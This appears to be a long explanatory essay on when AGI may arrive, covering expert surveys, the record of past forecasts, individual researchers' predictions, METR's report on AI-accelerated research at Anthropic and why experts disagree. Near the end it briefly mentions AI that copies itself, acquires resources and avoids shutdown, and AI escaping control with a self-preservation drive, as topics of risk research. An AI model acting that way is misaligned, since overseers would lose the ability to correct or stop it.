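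A wide curve can also mean that individual respondents are unsure or that they disagree with each other. If the average is 50% for 2047, every respondent may have answered 50%, or half may be certain that HLMI will exist by then and the other half certain that it won't. In practice there is a lot of both. Sarma and colleagues give an example from the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people predict. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's prize problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower.

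### Tasks and occupations

In every round of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for automating all occupations was decades later than the date for automating all tasks. In 2024 the gap was 56 years. This is hard to make sense of, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. The chance of automating all occupations by a given year must therefore be at least as high as the chance of automating all tasks by then, but the respondents as a group put it far lower. AI Impacts gives most questions to only a random subset of respondents, so few of them would have had reason to notice the conflict.

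According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and wording may contribute. Both questions are about what machines could do, but the word "occupation" may make respondents think about whether anyone would employ a machine as a priest or let one run a court. Respondents also answer questions about particular occupations, such as AI researcher, before the question about all occupations. Thinking about how a surgeon spends the day may make them more cautious than considering machines in the abstract.

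The arithmetic of combining tasks could have a similar effect. Suppose a researcher thinks a job consists of 20 tasks and gives each one a 95% chance of being automatable by 2050. If the tasks are independent, the chance that machines will be able to do all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A person who breaks the job down in this way will give a much later date than one who only considers whether machines will probably be able to do the work. But the HLMI question covers every task in every job, so the same reasoning should make people even more cautious about HLMI. Respondents gave much earlier dates for HLMI, which suggests that many of them don't reason this way when the question is abstract. If so, neither date is simply the right one. The occupation question may make people think harder about the details, or it may lead them to consider obstacles unrelated to what machines can do.

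The latest round contains another puzzling pair of answers. Respondents estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind on the Clay Institute's list. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median estimate of about 2054, which is 12 years after the same survey's date for machines that are better than people at everything. Few people would be comfortable defending both dates together, although they don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still need years to solve a problem that has defeated them all.

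### Different definitions, different forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI more precisely for its panel, as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the panel's latest estimates in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

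The assumption makes the date sound earlier than it is. If someone's own answers matched both medians for the experts, their overall probability of AGI by 2050 would be

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and they would not reach even odds until some time later. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be leaving out the one chance in five that it doesn't arrive this century.

Forecasters on Metaculus, which is open to anyone, predict much earlier dates for less demanding targets. In late July 2026, their median dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system". Each question defines its target by a fixed list of tests. A weakly general system must pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a set of language puzzles, and master an old video game. A general AI system must pass a harder Turing test, score highly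 on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car.

The Metaculus definition is easier to meet in some ways and harder in others. A machine could pass all its tests and still be worse than a good accountant at accounting, while one that outperformed professionals in every office job might be unable to assemble the car. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters. Cybernews used a looser definition than either, and more than a fifth of its respondents said AGI was already here.

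### How past forecasts have done

Most of these dates are too far away to check, but forecasters have also made many near-term predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI and other subjects, and it later scored those that had come due. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI performance, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

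The Institute's newer expert panel made similar mistakes. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with the results. In 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but by his count the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

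Some other forecasts were closer. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

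Todd attributes some of his own errors to treating equal gains in percentage points as equal amounts of progress. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems in a test, and its odds of solving each one double every two months. After two months it solves about 4%. Someone who expects another two points every two months will predict a score of 20% a year and a half after the start, but if the odds keep doubling, it will be about 91%. Forecasters who don't allow for this will be surprised by almost every new test that starts out very hard.

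The mathematics forecasts were the worst. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, researchers' median date for the milestone was 2054, which was about 28 years too late if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution or the Riemann proof counts. A strict judge might object that people chose the method for the Riemann proof, or might wait for the Clay Institute's verdict. But even a dispute over whether the milestone had been met would have seemed unlikely by 2026, given that forecast. Todd had given the milestone a 7% chance of being met by the end of 2027. He partly blames his assumption that problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, would be much easier for AI than problems that need new ideas.

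Todd concludes that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. He says it would have worked pretty well to assume that what those company heads promised in six months would take six to 18. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly says recent test results suggest that the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

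This record is informative, but the failed forecasts are less independent of one another than their number suggests. FrontierMath, competitive programming and the Olympiad all reward reasoning with answers that a program or an examiner can check. Developers learned how to train models for that in 2024, and one surprise of that size could make many forecasts wrong at once. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he might judge optimists more kindly, though he is frank about his own misses.

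The size of the errors varied by subject, so it would also be a mistake to move every date earlier by the same proportion. Forecasters were furthest off on tests, much closer on how widely people would use AI at work, and right about economic growth. The definitions used by AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute depend on entire occupations, where work is hard to check and much of it is unlike a test. Experts may be underestimating progress there too, but the FrontierMath results don't show this.

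### What the surveys can support

Surveys are most useful for disproving claims about what researchers think. The field has not rejected AGI, since only 3.9% of Cybernews' respondents thought it impossible and the experts on the Institute's panel typically give it an 80% chance this century. Researchers also don't agree that scaling is enough. Only a minority held that view in each survey that asked, and the researchers in Michael's survey had greatly overestimated how common it was.

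Surveys are much less useful for deciding whether the majority is right. Most respondents don't build the largest models, and many have never studied what such models lack. If 76% of a group doubts that current approaches will succeed, that is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but the percentage adds little once someone has done so. The majority could also be right for the wrong reasons, for instance if respondents mistrust neural networks but current approaches fail only because the money for training runs out.

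A single date such as 2042 is even less reliable, because a different but reasonable wording or method of calculation would move it by decades. AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly the same, so changes between its surveys are more trustworthy, and they show that researchers' expectations shifted sharply after 2022. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends asking for them anyway, because anyone deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already acting on a guess about its benefits and harms, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own.

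## What have leading researchers predicted, and how have their predictions moved?

A well-known researcher's forecast isn't necessarily more accurate than a survey's median, but the researcher can explain why it changed. The table covers ten people, using their own posts, essays, talks and interviews. They include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

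| Researcher | Earliest clear forecast | Latest clear forecast | Target and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | March 2023: 20 years or less | August 2025: 5 to 20 years | General-purpose AI, later AGI |
| Bengio | 2023: 5 to 20 years | April 2025: about 5 years | Human-level AI; the later date assumes that a trend in the length of tasks AI can do continues |
| LeCun | March 2024: at least 10 years, probably many more | December 2025: 5 to 10 years at best, possibly over 20 | Human-level AI; the short date assumes no unexpected obstacle |
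| Sutton | January 2015: 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | No newer date; in September 2025 he called the succession to digital intelligence inevitable | Human-level AI, with a 10% chance of never |
| Hassabis | May 2023: a few years, perhaps a decade | May 2026: possible within 5 years | AGI; he thinks it may need one or two more breakthroughs |
| Legg | 2009: most likely 2025, average 2028 | December 2025: 50% by 2028 | Human-level AGI, later "minimal AGI"; assumes no catastrophe such as nuclear war |
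| Sutskever | July 2023: possible by 2030 | November 2025: 5 to 20 years | Superintelligence, later a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people |
| Karpathy | October 2025: about 10 years | The same | AGI that can do any economically valuable task |
| Marcus | May 2022: not by the end of 2029 | October 2025: not close | AGI, which the 2022 bet defined by five tests |
| Amodei | August 2023: 2 to 3 years | January 2026: possibly 1 to 2 years | First a model that seems well educated in an hour's conversation, later "powerful AI"; could take much longer |

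Amodei's later entry predicts a more capable system than his earlier one, so the change in date is not simply a delay. In 2023 he told Patel that a model might soon pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which fairly described the best models two years later. In October 2024 he wrote that "powerful AI", by which he means something smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could arrive as early as 2026. By January 2026 that date had slipped by a year or two at most.

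After Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 at even odds that it would not arrive by then. To win, Musk would have needed AI to pass three of five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating published proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk never took the bet. The last two tests look much easier after 2026, but the cooking test still looks hard. In the October 2025 lecture that R&D World describes, Marcus said society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close.

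### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton told CBS News in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. That May, he wrote on Twitter that he predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

He gave his reasons in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the LLMs of the time had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He said the networks might therefore have a better learning algorithm than the brain. Digital copies of a model can also share what they learn faster than people, who have to teach each other by talking. If 10,000 copies each study something different, they can combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what the others learned.

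Hinton's first reason shows that networks store knowledge well, not that they learn it efficiently. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hinton answered that a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples, but Chinchilla's results suggested that some of this ability comes from what the model had already learned. His point about copies is stronger, since developers already train models by combining updates from many machines. Combining updates helps much less after release, when the weights normally stay fixed.

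In 2023, Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years, and he repeated it to CNN in August 2025. This moved his forecast from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045. He had probably not become more pessimistic, because a forecast given as a number of years moves later whenever the forecaster repeats it.

### Legg's fixed date

Legg's forecast is easier to check because he gave a calendar year. On his blog in 2009, he wrote that human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025. The average of his forecast was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036. Two years later he kept the same forecast and described it as a log-normal curve, which is like a bell curve but with a longer tail toward later dates.

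He explained his reasoning to Patel in 2023. Around 2000, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He expected this growth to make algorithms that could use both increasingly valuable, so people would find them. This is close to Sutton's bitter lesson, which came almost 20 years later.

In December 2025 Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028, this time for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. He expected full AGI, which could also match the achievements of exceptional people, some years later.

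To keep his date at 2028 for 16 years, Legg must have either counted the progress of those years in favour of an early date or been forecasting something slightly easier than before. A log-normal curve with his peak and average, counted from the end of 2009, puts half the probability before about 2027. If he had learned only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, ruling out the years that had passed would have moved his 50% date to about 2031.

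In 2011, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, came out in 2022, though it couldn't hear. His date was a few years too early, but most people in 2011 would have been much further off.

### LeCun's dates

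LeCun rejects the term AGI but gives dates for human-level AI. These positions are consistent because a machine could match human intelligence even if that intelligence is specialised.

In March 2024 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that machines with memory, planning and an understanding of the world would take at least a decade and probably much more. That October he wrote on Twitter that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. LeCun said they did not really disagree, but added that it could take much longer, as things in AI almost always do.

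On the December 2025 podcast where he attacked the idea of general intelligence, LeCun said that in the most optimistic case, something close to human or perhaps dog intelligence could arrive in five to ten years. He thought it more likely that researchers would meet an obstacle they can't see yet, in which case it might take 20 years or more.

His best case overlaps with the ranges given by Hinton and Hassabis, though some press reports present him as the great pessimist. He gives more weight to late dates than they do, and expects the early ones only if his kind of world model works. Progress at his company and at OpenAI has not tested this forecast much, since LLMs can improve a great deal at mathematics without providing evidence for or against it.

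### Missing ideas and short timelines

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said today's systems were nowhere near human-level AGI, and that reaching it might take one or two more breakthroughs in areas such as continual learning and long-term memory. He still gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. In May he said at Google's developer conference that AGI was possible within five years and would be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", according to The Decoder.

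These statements are consistent if researchers are likely to find the missing ideas soon. Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs and each has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030. If the two are independent and nothing else is missing, the chance of AGI by then is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

Karpathy reasoned similarly but predicted a later date. He told Patel in October 2025 that AI agents could not yet learn continually or use computers well enough to replace an employee, and that fixing such problems would take about a decade. He and Hassabis name some of the same problems, so they seem to disagree mostly about how hard those problems are to fix.

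### Research, intelligence and the economy

People often say "AGI by 2028" when they mean one of three events that could be years apart. The first is automated AI research, in which machines do the work of the people who build them. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says this system would work under human supervision, so reaching the target wouldn't by itself mean that people were no longer involved in the research.

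The second is AGI, which requires ability far outside AI research, although some people define it much less strictly. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said AGI had already arrived, but his example was an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

The third is a large effect on the whole economy, which also depends on how quickly people adopt the technology. Hinton once mixed up the second and third kinds of forecast. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, which even perfect image analysis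 wouldn't replace.

The evidence that changed so many forecasts in November 2026 was about automated AI research.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks inside the company. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup came from AI. It reviewed internal test scores, spending on computing and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

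On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated overall that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

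The estimate includes three models that Anthropic had trained since the summer but not released, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 using fewer of the new models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People outside the company had not seen the best models, so they could have missed part of the acceleration.

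METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its *training* compute faster than before. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup, mostly by assisting human researchers, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

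Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the removals make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

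That is a believable reason to withhold them, but everyone else then has to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it depends on them for access, and one of the report's co-authors received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which could have given it a reason to look impressive. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's own public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which a company that only wanted to advertise its speed would be unlikely to do.

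The figure of 1.9 also depends on which periods and models are compared. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve its models faster than the world's best models are improving.

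### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, later postponed his predicted dates. By August 2026, he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group says AI will have reached this level when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In October, some newspapers were still reporting his outdated forecast of superintelligence in 2034.

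On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, which is not a safe assumption because Amodei called for a slowdown in September and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

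The main reason for the change was METR's report. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, then AI has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to make new forecasts. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, in a straight line gave a date in the second half of 2027. Extending the speedups that employees report gave mid-2028. They also took their old model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In half of those, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027.

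The last method treats an uncertain estimate as if it were a fact. Suppose the 4% was a sensible starting probability, and that METR was ten times as likely to report such a result if AI really had sped up progress 1.7 times. Then the chance that it really had is

(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29%

and most of the probability would stay with the slower futures. Lifland and colleagues could answer that the old model was wrong, so its 4% deserves little respect. But the same model then has to predict what happens next. They say themselves that they published quickly and that their analysis of where the model went wrong is preliminary. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, though several of them rely on figures from the same company over the same year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

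Mowshowitz also thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, but puts the chance below 50%.

### How much faster does AI make a researcher?

If AI really doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.

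A model's abilities depend on better algorithms as well as on more computing, so if computing grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment computing)

If only labour increases, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Several months of fast progress have used up the easy ideas, so the multiple must now be higher, maybe ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold speedup. Cotra was struck by how close the two figures were, though METR considered the polls very weak evidence. She argues that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

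In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he at first accepted this kind of reasoning and then changed his mind. He objects, among other things, that METR ruled out faster growth in computing for training but not for experiments. In Cotra's formula, if computing for experiments also tripled, three times the labour would be enough instead of nine times. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing, so it would be strange if Anthropic had not done so. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

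Tadepalli also doubts that the employees' answers mean what they seem to. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team or 30% of its computing. From this, Tadepalli calculates a speedup of only about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for progress overall.

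His own best guess is higher, and it probably should be. The survey asked 101 people at a different company about an imaginary trade, and few people like the idea of losing colleagues. But asking what people would sacrifice seems a better measure than asking them for a multiple in a chat poll. Someone who saved four hours on one task that morning may answer "five times".

OpenAI's other figures also suggest a smaller effect. Its index of model abilities has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher if the two are comparable. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor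 a training run but only 29% of requests to build training environments. OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier". OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic may be ahead, since its acceleration appears most clearly in models that nobody outside the company has used. But Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind has caught up on public tests, even though its own figures for automated research look more like OpenAI's. If better internal models gave a company a decisive advantage, its rivals should be falling behind.

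### From faster AI research to AGI

METR studied how quickly one company improves its models, so its findings are most relevant to predicting when AI research will be automated. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees a strong case for expecting full automation of AI research sooner, and a more moderate case for expecting that automation to set off an accelerating rise to superintelligence.

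Tadepalli thinks the AI Futures Project assumes too easily that an AI system that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. METR's report is no reason to abandon the view that progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields.

But the report should matter to people who think current systems lack a component, if they think that component is an idea. Finding a way for networks to learn continually is AI research, and a machine that does AI research well might find one sooner than people would. Hassabis's predicted date could then move earlier even if he is right about what current systems lack. LeCun's might move less, because a world model also has to learn from physical events, which faster programming can't speed up.

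## Why do researchers who see the same evidence disagree?

After METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, while Tadepalli argued that superintelligence would not arrive that year. Both sides had read the report. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must reach the same conclusion if they start with the same probabilities and each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that people may start with different probabilities and may find it hard to establish what others honestly believe.

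Researchers could disagree because they are answering different questions, start from different assumptions, have seen different things in their work, or stand to gain from a particular answer.

### Different questions

Lifland and Tadepalli were partly discussing different events, since an AI could outdo human AI researchers without being superintelligent. Sarma and colleagues think much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from people discussing different things in this way. They identify three questions on which forecasts depend: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI ("capability"), how quickly AGI would change the economy ("diffusion"), and how quickly AI would keep improving once it matched people at the most important mental tasks ("takeoff"). "Scaling maximalists" expect current methods to produce AGI by the early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates"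 think AGI will require new ideas first, and their dates range from the 2030s to after 2050. These two groups roughly match the sufficiency and component views. "Economic skeptics", such as Narayanan and Kapoor, disagree with the others mostly about diffusion, so they can accept an early date for the technology itself.

People who think current systems lack something needed for general intelligence can also disagree about whether those systems could help invent it. If inventing it takes a kind of creativity that LLMs don't have, faster AI research at Anthropic is much weaker evidence that AGI is close.

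Different definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) don't fully explain the disagreement, because people given the same definition still disagreed widely in a survey by Field (2025). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* defined AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Only 27% agreed that "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the answers averaged 2.54 with a standard deviation of 1.18, compared with 1.41 if they had been spread evenly over all five points.

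Some of them may have disagreed about what counts as an existing paradigm. Even so, different definitions seem to explain much of the argument over when AGI will arrive or whether it already has, but much less of the argument over whether current methods are enough to reach it.

### Trends and mechanisms

Supporters of the sufficiency view often argue from trends. Error has fallen with scale for years, so they expect it to keep falling and new abilities to keep appearing. Many critics want to know how predicting text could produce the missing abilities, and don't think a trend explains that. One of Field's respondents objected that if Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, continued long enough, transistors would become smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any atom.

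The respondent is right that no such trend can last forever, but we can't infer from this when it will end. Someone who rejected Moore's law for this reason in 1975 would have missed decades of faster computers. The critics have a similar problem, because nobody has derived the point at which LLMs must stop improving. Transformer calls the case against scaling "just a hunch" that such a crude strategy couldn't create superintelligence. This is unfair to Pearl and LeCun, who give reasons, although we can't work out from those reasons when progress will stop.

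The two habits of mind can lead people to read the same results differently. Suppose a model must get ten tokens in a row right to answer a question, and its accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as it grows. If the tokens are independent, its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A researcher who scores whole answers will see an ability appear suddenly and may want an explanation, while one who scores single tokens will see steady progress. Sarma and colleagues describe research that found many apparently sudden jumps in ability disappear when researchers change the scoring.

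Different starting points can also make a disagreement grow as evidence comes in. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods are enough, and Ben thinks there is a 5% chance. Both then see a result that they consider three times as likely if current methods are enough as if they aren't. Ana should move to 75% and Ben to 14%, so the gap between them widens from 45 percentage points to 61 even though both have reasoned correctly. After five independent results of this strength, Ana would be at 99.6% and Ben at 93%. Different starting points therefore can't sustain a large disagreement indefinitely if people agree on how strongly each result supports a conclusion, but researchers often disagree about this too. Chollet thought o3's score on his puzzles showed the value of a new idea, while OpenAI's researchers saw o3 as an LLM with more training.

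### What happened when forecasters debated for eight weeks

The best test of whether discussion can resolve this sort of disagreement comes from a related dispute, about whether AI will destroy humanity. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organisers expected the 11 worried participants, who were AI safety researchers and other people well informed about AI, to put the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover) above 10%.

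For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this slight convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out.

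The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is an average that includes the chance that no such AI is found, so finding one could change minds much more.

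Collecting more facts can't settle an argument between people who disagree about what those facts imply, so some possible events would hardly have helped. Ten of the 22 thought that economic growth above 15% in a single year would make a catastrophe more likely, because it would mean that AI had become very powerful. Eight thought it would make one less likely, because it would show that people had managed to control the AI. The other four thought it would make no difference.

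The two groups agreed that by 2100 AI would very likely exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that people would still be needed for some important tasks, that robots would improve slowly, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Two sceptics said they would change their views on AI progress if machines could learn from sensory data as people do, which is close to what LeCun is trying to build.

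Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the sceptics and the worried participants differed in their whole outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. For example, many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents. The worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

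This is nearly the reverse of the argument over scaling, in which the optimists trust the trend and many of the critics want a theory. In both arguments, people disagree about which kinds of evidence deserve weight, though neither side always prefers theory. Two months of careful discussion may hardly change that disagreement.

The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics were general forecasters, so machine-learning researchers might converge more. But convergence is also weak in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done research with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

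### Tools and agents

Field also found two outlooks among AI experts. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that people could always turn them off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw future AI as an agent that might escape control expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophes.

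Field's "controllable tool" outlook is different from the tool view of machine learning. A machine could have general intelligence and still do only what people ask, so someone can have the "controllable tool" outlook and also hold the sufficiency view. Field drew the two clusters from a set of closely linked beliefs that did not include the statement that existing paradigms can produce AGI. The clusters are good evidence that people who share one opinion about AI often share others, but weak evidence that a person's cluster explains their position in this dispute.

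Field suggests that some scepticism about risk comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. People who were more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all pursue things like resources and survival, were less likely to say that others overstated the risk. The correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. People who already worry about the risk may also be more likely to read about safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's debate counts against Field's explanation too, because its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments, could summarise them well, and barely changed their minds. Field also asked people to read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and found no clear effect on their opinions.

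Different starting assumptions seem to best explain why researchers who define general intelligence the same way still disagree about whether deep learning leads to it. However, most of the direct evidence for this comes from the debate about AI risk.

### Training and workplace

Many of the best-known critics think AI lacks what they have spent their careers studying. Pearl says it lacks causal reasoning, Sutton says it lacks learning from experience, Marcus wants symbols, and Jordan wants statistics and economics. This could mean that experts overrate their own subject, but it could equally mean that they chose the subject because they thought it mattered, or that they know its problems better than anyone else does. These examples are also hand-picked, and it is easy to find researchers whose training doesn't explain their views. Wilson and LeCun work on machine learning at the same university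 and disagree about whether AGI makes sense. Sutskever did as much as anyone to make scaling succeed and then announced a return to the age of research.

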